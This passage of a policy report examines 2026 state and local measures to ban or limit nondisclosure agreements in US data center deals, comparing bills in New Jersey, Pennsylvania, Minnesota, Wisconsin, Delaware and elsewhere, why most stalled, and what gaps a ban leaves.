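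Older agreements are harder to fix because the county can't change a signed contract on its own. Allen had said that following the new policy was "clearly optional" for companies with existing NDAs. According to Arizona Luminaria, the board's 2026 memo included a sample letter asking those companies to comply within 30 days to keep their NDAs active. The county seems to be acting as if it can withdraw secrecy, but whether it can end an NDA early would depend on the agreement's terms.

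The reforms came too late for the vote on Project Blue's land. Amazon then withdrew after the project switched from water to air cooling, Axios reported in *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). The county had therefore spent two years protecting the identity of a company that no longer planned to run the site. Beale said it was confident of finding another customer. Schutte (2026) reported in *Site Work Begins at Project Blue Data Center Near Houghton and I-10* that work on the site had begun by April 2026.

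Tucson has adopted its own NDA template too, and its mayor, Regina Romero, described the agreements as "a tool, not a default," according to Arizona Luminaria. A bill in the Arizona Legislature, *nondisclosure agreements; information; prohibition*, would limit what NDAs can cover instead of how long they last. Local governments could not agree to hide a company's water, gas or electricity use, its emissions or its waste, but the company could still keep its name and the parcels it wanted secret. This would give residents some of the most useful facts without driving up land prices.

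### New Jersey would deny the permit

New Jersey's Senate Bill 4304 would bar a developer applying to build a data center from making an NDA with the bodies that approve development or with anyone selling it land. The developer would also have to attest that nobody on the buyer's side had made an agreement with the seller that concealed the plans or prevented public review. If the developer broke these rules, officials could not approve its site plan or subdivision, or grant any other approval it needed. BillTrack50's *NJ S4304* (2026) summarizes the bill as introduced, and NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026) describes the same main terms in the version the Senate passed.

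A company that gets a forbidden NDA from a Delaware county loses only the NDA, but in New Jersey it could lose the whole project.

New Jersey's bill also covers landowners, whom Delaware's ban leaves out. Confidentiality clauses like the one the Huddlestons signed in Mason County, Kentucky, would be unenforceable, so the first farmer to learn about a project could warn the others. That could raise the price developers pay for land. But the bill prohibits agreements to conceal a project without requiring developers to disclose their plans, so a shell company could still buy land without telling the sellers what it was for.

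An attestation works only if someone can catch a false one. Often only the developer and the seller know about an NDA between them, so a planning board might depend on an unhappy seller to report it. The rule could also be too strict. A company that cancels an NDA still can't truthfully attest that it never made one, and neither summary mentions a way to correct this or an exception for agreements signed before the bill becomes law.

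Neither summary includes a requirement that the developer name the end user. A lawyer for a New Jersey project could truthfully sign the attestation and still refuse to identify the company at a public hearing, as happened in Mason County. The ban also appears not to cover a state agency that recruits employers but doesn't approve land use.

New Jersey lawmakers have tried this idea in two sessions. They introduced an Assembly bill and a matching Senate bill in December 2025, and both died on January 12, 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NJ A6181* (2025) and *NJ S5003* (2025). The Assembly version returned the next day as A2774, and a Senate bill, S-4304, followed in May. In July, North Dakota's memo listed New Jersey among the states where such bills had stalled. But a Senate committee approved a substitute text on October 1, and the full Senate passed it 38 to 0 on October 22, according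 to PolicyRisk (2026).

The Assembly had taken no recorded action on S-4304 by October 26. FastDemocracy's *A 2774* (2026) lists no action on the Assembly's own bill after its referral to committee in January. The legislative session runs through 2027, so the Assembly still has time to act.

### Fines in Michigan and Ohio

Michigan Senate Bill 1049 and Ohio House Bill 695 would fine officials up to $1,000 for signing secrecy agreements and let the state attorney general sue to collect the fine. Michigan's bill covers state and local officers and employees. Ohio's covers only local officials but would also void the agreement. It would apply to deals like the one in Piqua, where the city promised not to reveal who owned J5 LLC.

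A $1,000 fine is small compared with the cost of a data center, but the official would pay it instead of the company. A part-time township official might well refuse to sign a secrecy agreement rather than face a lawsuit from the attorney general. The fine would also make refusing easier, because an official could tell a persistent developer that signing was illegal. Florida could also have fined individuals under its abandoned ban, which defined an agency to include officers and public employees.

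A fine does little about agreements that officials sign before they know what the project is. In Ohio, such an agreement would be void. North Dakota's memo mentions no clause in Michigan's bill that would void the agreement, so a Michigan official might fear being fined for signing and sued for talking. Courts often refuse to enforce contracts that the law forbids, but a town clerk may not want to rely on that.

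The Ohio and Michigan bills were both still in their first committees when North Dakota's legislative staff surveyed them in July. Ohio's had been there since February and Michigan's since late June. Both bills will lapse if they haven't passed by the end of 2026, when the states' two-year sessions end.

### Pennsylvania's bills

Pennsylvania exempts data center computers from its sales tax, and House Bill 2359 would add conditions for getting that exemption. According to North Dakota's memo, the conditions include a ban on NDAs between data centers and state or local agencies, and requirements to certify, disclose and report other information.

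The memo doesn't explain exactly how the ban and the exemption would work together. If a company lost its exemption over an NDA, the penalty would be far larger than any of the fines. Pennsylvania's sales tax is 6%, so a company buying $1 billion of equipment would owe $60 million without the exemption. The penalty would be a weaker deterrent for a company that didn't need the tax break. Governor Josh Shapiro's August order already ties the exemption to his development standards, but not to a ban on NDAs.

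Another bill would add the ban to Pennsylvania's public records law, the Right-to-Know Law. It would bar agencies from signing a data center agreement that requires confidentiality or "otherwise restricts the agency from disclosing information," according to Brechner News' *Bills would prohibit secrecy in data center agreements* (2026). The records law applies to townships and counties as well as the state, so the ban would cover local officials, who can still sign such agreements under Shapiro's order. The bill went to an energy committee in April.

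House Bill 2359 got further, reaching the Senate Finance Committee on July 10. In August, Joe Ciresi, a Democratic representative with his own bill against NDAs, welcomed the governor's order and criticized "Senate Republican inaction" on bills the House had passed. His statement, *Ciresi applauds Shapiro's executive order on data centers, prohibition on NDAs* (Pennsylvania House Democrats), said the order included provisions from his bill.

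Senate Republicans then began to act on NDAs. By October 1, a Senate committee had approved Republican Senator Tracy Pennycuick's bill to prohibit data center developers from having NDAs with state and local governments. *Pa. Senate committee advances bill to prohibit NDAs in data center development* reported that the bill would go to a vote of the Senate. Pennsylvania's two-year session ended on November 30, so any of these bills not passed by then would have to start again in 2027.

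### Making companies disclose specific facts

A disclosure requirement can help residents learn about a project even when nobody has signed an NDA. It can also apply to a company that never privately discusses its plans with officials.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven data center bills on September 21, 2026. Of these, Assembly Bill 2469 prevents local governments from approving a new or expanded data center until the developer discloses its projected water use. Assembly Bill 2619 requires operators to report their water sources and their estimated or actual consumption, and Assembly Bill 1577 adds other reporting requirements. *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash* (Maxwell, 2026) describes none of the seven as restricting NDAs.

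The disclosure required by Assembly Bill 2469 is well timed, because officials can't vote until they have the developer's projection. A developer could still provide it shortly before the vote, since Maxwell's summary mentions no minimum notice. If the developer underestimates, the reports under Assembly Bill 2619 should help, because a town could compare the projection with what similar buildings have used.

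Senate Bill 887, another of the seven, makes data centers ineligible for blanket exemptions from environmental review. These reviews normally produce public documents, so the public may learn as much about a project from them as from the reporting rules. Projects that meet the state's water and energy standards can still get a shorter review.

Newsom had vetoed a water-reporting bill the year before because he first wanted to understand its effects on businesses and consumers. KQED's *Newsom Signs New Restrictions on Data Center Development* reported that opposition to data centers had grown since then. The Data Center Coalition opposed the 2026 bills and argued that more regulation could make California less competitive.

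New Jersey also has a reporting law, separate from its bill on NDAs. Governor Mikie Sherrill signed it on August 27, 2026, saying that companies "often treat their usage statistics like a trade secret." Every six months, data center operators must report their total energy use, peak daily water use, water sources and backup power to the state's utility regulator. *Sherrill’s weak data center reporting is barely better than Murphy’s subsidy* (2026) objects that the law does nothing to stop new data centers. A more practical problem for residents facing a proposal is that the reports describe data centers already running.

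Oklahoma's House Bill 2992, which the legislature passed in 2026, covers electricity customers that use 75 MW or more at their peak. If they buy land, they must notify the state's utility regulator, the county commissioners and the owners of adjacent property within 60 days.

Developers often don't buy land until late in a project, so this notice may come late too. In Mason County, most of the owners who received offers signed contracts that would take effect only if the project went ahead. Under a rule like Oklahoma's, the 60 days might not have started until after the county had approved the rezoning. The law may even encourage developers to delay buying. The neighbors who receive the notice could own the next parcels a developer wants, so the developer has good reason to get them all under contract before completing any purchase.

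On June 4, 2026, New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would impose disclosure requirements along with a one-year pause on state permits for data centers above 20 MW. *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (New York State Senate, 2026), the sponsor's announcement, emphasizes environmental reviews and separate utility rates. According to North Dakota's memo, developers would also have to hold at least one in-person hearing in the host community, with 30 days' notice, and give a detailed account of the project's energy use, water use, wastewater and financial benefits.

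A month would be less than Pima County's 90 days but far better than what residents got in many of the cases described earlier. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill by July 14, when she imposed her own one-year moratorium on data centers above 50 MW. She also ordered state agencies to develop long-term rules. The memo lists no hearing or disclosure terms, so those may depend on the bill.

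The AI Now Institute has proposed that Congress limit trade-secret claims. Unlike with the state measures, a company could not avoid a national rule by choosing another state.

The table lists the main measures. The status of each is the latest reported.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What must be public | When | Sanction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida SB 484 | Economic development agencies | Records of a company's data center plans, on request, unless another exemption applies | 12 months after the company asks for confidentiality, at the latest | None specific to the time limit | In force since July 1, 2026 |
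| Pima County policy | County government | Project details, including company names | 90 days before a county vote | None reported | Adopted September 2025; extended September 2026 |
| New Jersey S-4304 | Developers and their agents | No set list; bans NDAs with approving bodies and land sellers | Attestation as part of the application | No approval; NDA unenforceable | Passed Senate October 22, 2026; no Assembly action by October 26 |
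| Michigan SB 1049 | State and local officials | No set list; bans NDAs | From signing | Fine of up to $1,000 | In committee, July 2026 |
| Ohio HB 695 | Local officials | No set list; bans NDAs | From signing | Fine of up to $1,000; NDA void | In committee, July 2026 |
| Pennsylvania HB 2359 | State and local agencies; companies seeking the tax exemption | Required disclosures and reports; bans NDAs | Not reported | Apparently loss of the exemption | In Senate committee, July 2026; session ended November 30 |
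| Pennsylvania Right-to-Know bill | State and local agencies | No set list; bans NDAs | From signing | None reported | In committee, May 2026; session ended November 30 |
| California AB 2469 | Developers and local governments | Projected water use | Before local approval | No approval | Signed September 21, 2026 |
| California AB 2619 | Data center operators | Water sources and consumption, reported as estimates or actual figures | Not reported | None reported | Signed September 21, 2026 |
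| New Jersey reporting law | Data center operators | Energy and water use, reported to the utility regulator | Every six months | None reported | Signed August 27, 2026 |
| Oklahoma HB 2992 | Customers using 75 MW or more | Land purchase, to regulators, the county and neighbors | Within 60 days after the purchase | None reported | Passed by the legislature in 2026 |
| New York moratorium bill | Data center developers | Energy, water, wastewater and financial benefits | Hearing with 30 days' notice | None reported for nondisclosure | Passed June 4, 2026; unsigned in mid-July |

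## Why did so many states take up bans in 2026, and why have most failed?

Lawmakers took up NDA bans in 2026 largely because secret data center projects had angered voters of both parties in their districts. Business groups opposed the bans. Most of the bills whose fate is known died in committee or ran out of time, although those that reached a floor vote usually passed that chamber.

### How the idea spread

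Polls help explain why legislators wanted to act on data centers, but they don't show that voters were asking for an NDA ban. Noël's national figures and Quinnipiac's figures for Pennsylvania show large majorities against local data centers, but they measure opposition to the buildings rather than to secrecy about them. A person can oppose a data center whose owner is well known, or welcome one and still want to know who is building it.

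The same caution applies to the elections of November 3, 2026. Voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win came in Harwood, North Dakota, near a site where Applied Digital, the developer of the Boyce campus, is building. But the measures concerned limits on construction, and Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

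Port Washington, Wisconsin, is a closer test of anger about how officials handle these deals. Critics tried to recall the mayor, accusing him of failing to inform the public properly about a $15 billion campus nearby. The recall effort failed, but in April the city's voters approved a measure that requires their consent for certain large development incentives. LexisNexis, whose State Net service tracks legislation, said it appeared to be the first local ballot measure related to data centers.

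Several sponsors of NDA bans came from places where officials had kept a project quiet. Drew Roach, a Republican in Minnesota's House, represents Farmington, where five city leaders signed an NDA in 2023. State senator Grant Hauschild represents Hermantown, where an environmental group counted more than 20 government staff and at least four elected officials with NDAs. In Wisconsin, nearly 10,000 people followed a Facebook group against a data center planned in Representative Clint Moses's district. NDAs had covered four of the state's seven major projects, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026). National coverage also connected local complaints to legislation. *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* (Hawkins, 2026) features a former sheriff's deputy in Boyce who objected to the agreements there.

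The bans also had sponsors from both parties. Roach wrote Minnesota's House bill with Emma Greenman of the Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party (DFL), the state's Democratic party. North Dakota's bill came from Senators Mathern, a Democrat, and Sorvaag, a Republican. In Wisconsin, two Republicans led the main bill, and Democrats included a ban in their own broader data center bill.

An NDA ban is easy for both parties to support, including legislators who like data centers, because it doesn't stop any project or cost the state any tax revenue. Roach said his bill didn't mean he was against data centers, and Greenman told a committee that the public should be involved "whether you like or don't like data centers."

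### How many bills there were

NDA bans were a small part of a large wave of data center legislation. LexisNexis counted nearly 300 bills in 39 states by May 15, 2026, up from 170 bills in 30 states in early February. The firm MultiState counted more than 300 in the first six weeks of 2026, compared with 267 in all of 2025, according to a July memo from the North Dakota Legislature. MultiState probably used a broader definition, since LexisNexis counted only bills with "data center" in the title or summary.

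The content of the bills also changed. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) compared 473 bills from the 2026 legislatures with 308 from the previous few years. About 32% of the older bills would have created or increased incentives for data centers, but only 11% of the newer ones. Bernard tracks the bills for an environmental justice group, but a few debatable classifications wouldn't erase a shift this large.

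Lawmakers in at least 28 states proposed changes to data center tax incentives in 2026, according to the North Dakota memo, and 15 states considered a pause on new projects. Miller found proposed NDA bans in more than a dozen. An NDA ban was therefore only one of several bills that many legislators could choose from when they heard complaints about data centers.

### Minnesota's two defeats

Minnesota's Senate came within one vote of adopting a ban in 2025. On April 25, Senator Erin Maye Quade, a DFL member, moved to add one to SF 3045, a long bill about state government and elections. Her amendment would have barred counties, cities and towns from agreeing to hide information about a potential data center and made any such agreement void.

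The Minnesota proposal would also have covered existing agreements. The text in the journal of the Minnesota Senate (2025) applied to any contract in force on or after August 1, 2025, and required municipalities to post forbidden agreements on their websites. Farmington would have had to publish its 2023 NDA if the agreement was still in force.

Times in the Minnesota Senate's *Senate Bill Log* (2025) suggest that the Senate spent about 40 minutes on the amendment, longer than on any other that day. Opponents argued that NDAs are a normal part of commercial negotiations and protect financial offers, according to Citizen Portal's *Senate rejects amendment that would ban NDAs for data-center negotiations* (2025). They also warned that a ban could discourage development, especially in small towns. Several senators preferred a deadline for telling the public. Citizen Portal's account is an AI-generated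 summary that misspells Maye Quade's name, so it is at best a rough guide to the debate.

The vote was 32 to 32, and a tie defeats an amendment. Three Republicans joined 29 DFL senators in favor, while five DFL senators joined 27 Republicans against. If one of those five had switched sides, the Senate would have adopted the ban, though the evenly divided House would still have had to agree.

Hauschild was one of those five. The public learned of Hermantown's data center five months later. The next year, Hauschild introduced a ban of his own. The obvious explanation is the uproar at home.

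Greenman and Roach's bill, HF 4077, was broader than Maye Quade's amendment. It covered agreements with private parties about any kind of project, and it applied to school districts and port authorities as well as cities and counties. The League of Minnesota Cities' *Lawmakers Consider Limits on Local Government Use of Nondisclosure Agreements* describes these provisions as early amendments to the bill.

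Residents and local officials dominated the first House hearing, on March 11, 2026. Ashley Grimm, a commissioner in St. Louis County, testified that commissioners had signed NDAs with Google the year before, giving the company up to five years to build relationships without the public present. Richard Hilton of Hermantown said residents wanted to know about pollution and their wells, not secret engineering plans. Minnesota Women's Press reported their testimony in *How Policy Around Data Centers and NDAs Are Moving*, with funding from CURE, an advocacy group that backed the bill.

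Nobody spoke against the bill, though Jonathan Cotter of the Minnesota Chamber of Commerce sent a letter objecting to a "blanket approach." The committee approved the bill by voice vote with no audible dissent and sent it to the House floor.

The bill never got a floor vote. On March 23, Peggy Scott, the Republican who co-chaired the House judiciary committee, asked for it to come to her committee first. At the hearing on April 9, the Chamber and another business group, the Minnesota Business Partnership, testified against the bill, and nine Republicans voted it down.

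Scott objected that residents could already request NDAs under the state's public records law, the Data Practices Act. "What I'm encouraging here is for citizens to be more diligent," she said (Arola, 2026, *After setback in the House, ban on Minnesota NDAs has narrow path*). A records request did make information about the Hermantown project public, but by then, according to Minnesota Women's Press, the project had been moving forward since 2023. Greenman replied that under Scott's approach, people could find out about a project only "when they ask all the questions all the time."

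Other Republicans argued that a ban would take control away from local governments. Roach answered that it would give control back to residents. House Republican leaders then refused to revive the bill, saying it had missed a deadline. That led Roach and Greenman to accuse their opponents of stalling until time ran out. Roach said the bill had reached the floor on time before Scott's committee took it back.

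The Senate version, SF 4379, did better in committee. It won an 8-2 vote on March 17, according to Report for Minnesota's *Lawmakers advance bills to lift secrecy surrounding data center projects*, and a second committee backed it in April. The Minnesota Legislature's official history, *SF 4379* (2026), ends on April 7, when the bill became eligible for a floor vote. Senators may not have seen much point in voting, because the bill could have gone back to Scott's committee if they had passed it.

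Hauschild's alternative, SF 4548, applied only to data centers. He first wrote it to cover elected officials, then widened it to include staff, so that employees would not be forbidden to tell the council what they knew about a project. He also drafted the ban as an amendment to another bill. The Minnesota Senate's *Amendment scs4555a38* applies only to agreements signed from August 2026 on, a concession to companies that already had agreements.

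None of these proposals became law. Minnesota's legislature adjourned in May without passing any new restrictions on data centers, according to KLFD's *Unions, industry halted new regulations on data centers*. Construction unions were among the opponents of new restrictions in general. Tom Dicklich, who heads the state's building trades council, wanted to see how the rules passed in 2025 worked before the state added more. KLFD reports that the opposition to the NDA ban itself came from business and industry groups.

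### Wisconsin's bill ran out of time

Republican Senator André Jacque introduced Senate Bill 969 on February 6, 2026. It would have barred companies and local governments from using NDAs to hide a data center project from the public or local officials. Like the later New Jersey bill, it had a strong penalty: local governments could not approve a project that broke the rules. Jacque said companies could still protect trade secrets.

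A Senate committee held a hearing that month, the Wisconsin Examiner reported. The Wisconsin Data Center Coalition and Wisconsin Manufacturers and Commerce, a business lobby, registered against the bill and told the news outlet Wisconsin Watch that NDAs are important in the early stages of a proposal. Jacque called that approach "a gag order." He said in WisPolitics' *Sen. Jacque* (2026) that a project should be able to "survive a little daylight" if it was good for the community.

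A legislative committee backed Wisconsin's bill 4 to 1 on March 13, but it failed ten days later without a Senate vote. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Senate Bill 969* (2026) records that it "failed to pass pursuant to Senate Joint Resolution 1," the wording Wisconsin uses for bills left unfinished when the session's regular business ends.

Wisconsin Public Radio had reported that the legislature planned to adjourn by the end of February. If the Assembly kept to that plan, a Senate vote in March would have come too late for the bill to become law. Jacque and Moses had also hoped to add their ban to another bill, but that didn't happen.

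Republican leaders were also dealing with a bigger data center bill, which failed too. Democrats opposed its renewable energy provision, and its Senate co-sponsor, Romaine Quinn, had still been looking for enough Republican votes to pass it, according to WisBusiness' *Senate committee signs off on data center bills*. The Democrats' bill combined an NDA ban with local referendums and a requirement for entirely new renewable power, and it failed under the same resolution, as BillTrack50 records. Both parties had proposed ending the secrecy, but the Democrats had tied their ban to terms that Republicans were unlikely to accept.

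Jacque's bill failed 45 days after it was introduced. Its late start made it easier to defeat, but six weeks can be enough time when legislative leaders want a bill to pass. Delaware's ban passed both chambers within 44 days of its introduction.

### Other bills that failed or stalled

In early September 2026, North Dakota's Senate voted down Senate Bill 2406, which would have prohibited agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about data centers and industrial projects and penalized violations. On September 2, a committee recommended rejecting the bill (North Dakota Monitor, *N.D. data center nondisclosure bill lacks support in committee*, 2026), and the Senate did so within two days (Erickson, *Bill banning data center & industrial project NDAs falls in the N.D. Senate*, 2026). The Greater North Dakota Chamber, the state's main business group, had submitted testimony against it (North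 Dakota Legislative Assembly, 2026).

A Utah ban introduced on February 23 got no further than the Senate Rules Committee. The session ends in early March, so the bill had less than two weeks. An AI-generated summary from the Better Utah Institute, an advocacy group, describes an unusually strong bill. A public body that signed a forbidden NDA would have had to post it online for at least five years, and residents could have sued to have it declared void.

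The July memo from North Dakota lists bills in Georgia, Illinois, Maryland, Oklahoma and South Dakota that "did not advance or otherwise stalled." That wording doesn't separate bills that legislators rejected from bills that ran out of time. In Maryland, the opponents included the counties' association as well as business groups. Legislators in Oklahoma and South Dakota were willing to regulate data centers and passed other laws on them in 2026, but chose to start with electricity costs. South Dakota's law requires utilities to set separate terms for data centers of 10 MW or more, and requires those data centers to pay the costs they cause.

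| Measure | How far it got | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota amendment to SF 3045 (2025) | Senate floor | Voted down, 32 to 32 |
| Minnesota HF 4077 | Second House committee | Voted down in committee |
| North Dakota SB 2406 | Senate floor | Voted down |
| Florida ban in SB 484 | Passed the Senate | Removed by the House |
| Minnesota SF 4379 | Eligible for a Senate floor vote | Ran out of time |
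| Wisconsin SB 969 | Cleared one Senate committee | Ran out of time |
| Utah bill | Senate Rules Committee | Apparently ran out of time |
| Georgia, Illinois, Maryland, Oklahoma and South Dakota bills | Introduced | Stalled by July 2026 |

### Was business opposition the reason?

Miller attributes these bills' poor record to significant opposition from business groups. The best evidence comes from Minnesota, where HF 4077 cleared its first committee without dissent when the Chamber had only sent a letter. It failed four weeks later, after two business groups testified in person. Roach said some of his Republican colleagues had listened to "special interests" instead of their constituents. But a different committee held the second vote, and Scott gave a reason of her own. Lobbying probably changed the outcome, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

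Wisconsin is a less clear case. Business groups registered against Jacque's bill early, but four of the five committee members voted for it. Senate leaders may have kept it off the floor to please those groups or because they were busy with the larger bill.

Delaware's ban passed almost unanimously. One possible reason is that it covers only data centers of 100 MW or more, so it doesn't affect factory or warehouse developers. Minnesota's HF 4077 covered every kind of project, and North Dakota's bill included industrial ones. Many chamber of commerce members will never build a data center, but those bills gave them a reason to object. Cotter criticized this breadth as a "blanket approach."

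Even a narrow bill can meet opposition or fail. Wisconsin's bill covered only data centers, but the state's manufacturers still opposed it. Minnesota's 2025 amendment was just as narrow, and it failed on the floor.

Where a bill dies seems to matter more. The Senates of Florida and New Jersey approved bans without a dissenting vote. North Dakota's Senate was an exception in 2026. Few legislators want to defend secret deals in a recorded vote when most of their constituents dislike data centers. Letting a bill wait in committee until the session ends is much easier. A business group that wants to stop a ban may therefore need to persuade only a committee chair, or the leader who decides which bills get a vote, rather than a majority of the chamber. Miller's explanation is consistent with Delaware's lopsided votes if lobbying works mainly at this stage.

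Only one of more than a dozen proposed NDA bans has become law, but most data center bills fail, including other proposed limits. By May 15, only ten of the 39 states with data center bills had enacted any, according to LexisNexis. By mid-July, no statewide pause on construction had become law through a legislature, though 15 states had considered one. Maine's legislature passed a pause, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it had no exemption for a $550 million project in Jay, a town that had lost its paper mill.

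Sponsors also had little leverage when they had to compromise. Higher electricity bills affect residents every month, whereas an NDA bothers them mostly when a project comes to their own town. Legislators could respond to public anger by voting to protect customers from paying for data centers' power, without banning NDAs. Florida's senators eventually did this when they accepted a bill without their ban.

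### After the November elections

In Minnesota's elections, the DFL won control of the House after a two-year tie and was on track for 77 of the 134 seats, according to the Minnesota Legislature. The party now controls both chambers, so Republicans on a House committee can no longer block an NDA ban by themselves. Because the two-year session is over, supporters will have to introduce a new bill in 2027.

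An NDA ban still might not pass. Five DFL senators voted against the 2025 amendment, and only Hauschild is known to have changed his position since. Business groups will presumably return to oppose it. Opponents of large data centers told KLFD they would be back in 2027 to push for tougher rules, and Senator Jen McEwen plans to reintroduce her two-year pause on new projects. A proposal like hers could take attention away from an NDA ban or make the ban look like a moderate compromise.

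The law firm Husch Blackwell expects Jacque's bill to return in Wisconsin. The firm's *The Data Center Reckoning Is Coming to Your State* calls it the session's most bipartisan proposal and the easiest for other states to copy. Florida's sponsor, Bryan Avila, has promised to take up NDAs again. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott has pledged to work with the legislature next session on annual reports of data centers' electricity and water use, but companies could still ask for NDAs under that plan.

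## Would a ban bring projects into the open?

A ban like Delaware's would probably bring some data center projects into the open sooner, mainly where officials already know which company is involved and want to tell residents. It would do much less where officials know nothing or prefer to keep quiet. By early December 2026, Delaware's law was less than six months old and Pennsylvania's order less than four, so there was little evidence of how they work in practice. But their wording, and that of some stricter bills that failed, gives a fair idea of which projects could stay hidden.

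### Where coverage runs out

A developer might ask a Delaware town for an NDA about a 90 MW data center, the first phase of a 300 MW campus. If one company plans the whole campus, the town probably can't make a binding promise of secrecy, because the law is based on capacity and covers potential development. The developer could still argue that each phase is a separate facility, especially if a different company owned each one or nobody had yet bought the land for the later phases. WBOC's account of the law mentions no rule for adding phases together.

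WHYY's *Delaware data center proposal continues to face public opposition* describes plans for a 1,200 MW campus of 11 buildings in Delaware City. The average building would draw 109 MW, enough to exceed the 100 MW threshold by itself. If a developer instead planned 11 buildings of 90 MW each, the campus would draw 990 MW, but no single building would reach the threshold. A court would probably treat the campus as one data center, but a town clerk presented with an NDA might be unsure.

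The 90 MW figure may also exclude cooling and other equipment, because developers sometimes quote only the power their computers need. If the whole building uses 1.2 times as much power as the computers, the total is 108 MW and the ban applies, but at 1.1 times the total is 99 MW and it doesn't. The law refers to the electricity a facility uses, so the total should count, but officials would have to know to ask for it.

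A Pennsylvania township that signs an NDA does not violate Governor Shapiro's order, which binds only agencies under the governor. Local officials may not know this. The Pennsylvania State Association of Boroughs' *New Data Center Website Announced* (2026), a notice to the state's boroughs, describes the order as prohibiting NDAs for proposed data centers and doesn't mention that it applies only to state agencies. The omission may reduce secrecy for a while, since an official who believes that NDAs are illegal has an easy reason to refuse one, but a developer's lawyer can quickly correct that belief.

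The township's NDA could not override the state's public records law, but it could stop a supervisor from answering questions at a meeting. It might also conflict with the developer's own commitments. Meyer (2026) reports in *What Shapiro's new data center order does* that the outreach plan in the governor's development standards includes information on a campus's size and electric demand. A developer that has agreed to those standards would have trouble insisting that a supervisor keep either secret.

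Townships can also bar themselves from signing nondisclosure agreements. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* recommends that local governments pass ordinances that do this. A later board could repeal such an ordinance, but it would have to vote in public to do so.

Counties often leave recruiting to a private or nonprofit development corporation, which creates a larger gap. In Delaware, a nonprofit called the Delaware Prosperity Partnership recruits employers with public and private money. The ban applies to state agencies, counties and municipalities, so a nonprofit could apparently still sign. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 318*, which failed in 2026, would have addressed this by covering "a county or an agent of a county." A Delaware court might also decide that a corporation had signed as the county's agent, but someone would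 first have to show that the county had asked it to sign.

If the corporation tells county officials the company's name, the corporation's NDA doesn't normally bind them, because they didn't sign it. A careful company would therefore insist that the corporation keep the name from them. The officials could then truthfully say that they had no NDA and didn't know which company was coming.

Pennsylvania's records law offers a partial remedy because it covers records held by a contractor that performs a governmental function for an agency, if the records directly relate to that function. In 2012 the state's Supreme Court applied this rule to a company that managed a publicly owned baseball stadium. A county that pays a nonprofit to recruit employers might therefore have to hand over the nonprofit's files on a data center.

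Neither state's measure covers an NDA between a developer and a landowner, like the ones that kept farmers in Mason County, Kentucky, from comparing offers. Wisconsin's failed bill probably would have covered them, because it would have barred a data center or its agent from making any agreement with the "purpose or effect" of concealing the project's details from the public, according to BillTrack50's *WI SB969* (2026). That wording would also fit an NDA with an electric utility.

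Delaware's ban doesn't mention utilities, but it may cover city-owned ones such as Dover's and Newark's, since a city presumably can't avoid the law by having its electric department sign a nondisclosure agreement. Privately owned utilities and cooperatives can still promise secrecy, and their staff may know a project's power demand before local officials do.

A shell company that tells officials nothing doesn't need an NDA with them, so a ban doesn't affect it. Even a ban's supporters can miss this, and the data center proposed for Limerick Township, Pennsylvania, may be an example. State senator Tracy Pennycuick, whose bill would ban NDAs between developers and governments, told Huangpu that the project's representative was "hiding behind the NDA." The project's lawyer, Ed Campbell, won't name the potential end users and hasn't said whether an NDA is the reason. If there is one, it is probably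 with those companies, because he won't tell the township's supervisors either. Pennycuick's bill wouldn't ban such an agreement.

Denials can be just as narrow. In Calvert County, Maryland, Amazon told The BayNet that neither it nor its subsidiaries had signed an NDA with the county. Such a statement doesn't rule out an NDA between a county and a developer, or between the developer and the building's future user. A ban like Delaware's would void the county's agreement but not the private one.

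Agreements that officials signed before the rules took effect will probably remain in force. Meyer reports that any NDAs Pennsylvania had already signed still stand, which would include the one between Amazon and the state's economic development secretary. The synopsis of Delaware's law also suggests that it covers only new agreements. Utah's bill explicitly applied only from its effective date.

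Old agreements matter because they can last for years. Pima County's NDA with Amazon was to run for up to five years, and a similar one signed in the spring of 2026 could last until 2031. Many of the projects that come up for a vote in the next year or two will have started before the bans, so residents may see little change at first.

### Why officials could still stay silent

A ban lets officials talk about a project but doesn't require them to. Only a disclosure duty would do that.

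Officials have their own reasons to keep quiet. They may want the tax revenue and worry that opponents will organize, or they may not want to announce a project that later falls through. A ban would change nothing in a city like Hermantown, which keeps developers' plans confidential with or without an NDA.

Companies might also tell officials less under a ban. Suppose, for illustration, that a company with an NDA tells officials 90% of what residents want to know, and officials pass on a tenth of it, so residents learn 9%. Without an NDA, suppose officials pass on 40% of what they hear. If the company now tells them half as much as before, residents learn 18%. If it tells them only 20% of what residents want to know, residents learn 8%, and officials know much less too. With these numbers, residents learn less under the ban only if the company cuts what it tells officials by more than three-quarters.

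Developers seem unlikely to respond to a ban by withholding power and water figures, because a utility can't study a connection without knowing the load, and a city can't promise water without knowing how much is needed. They could more plausibly withhold the end user's name, which officials rarely need to process an application. A ban may therefore do more to reveal a project's power and water use than to identify its end user.

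Some useful facts would never come up in private meetings between developers and officials. Madore's guide for states lists an NDA ban as one of five strategies, alongside required disclosures, impact studies, public notice and reporting on subsidies. Among enacted laws, it cites Texas Senate Bill 6 from 2025 as its example of a rule on disclosing whether a project is also seeking a power connection elsewhere. A town would want to know this because it may be one of several candidates for the same data center. Even without an NDA, town officials couldn't tell residents unless the developer had told them.

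### Records that officials can still withhold

Residents can request records in both states, but the exemptions in the states' records laws still apply. Delaware's Freedom of Information Act exempts "trade secrets and commercial or financial information obtained from a person" if it is privileged or confidential. That exemption could cover a developer's forecast of its power demand or a list of its customers, but it fits a company's name less well.

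The NDA ban might weaken this exemption a little. A company that wants its forecast kept secret would normally cite the county's promise as evidence that the information was confidential, but in Delaware that promise is now void for large data centers. The company could still mark the forecast "confidential" and argue that it keeps such figures from everyone, so the outcome would depend on how the state's attorney general or a court read the exemption.

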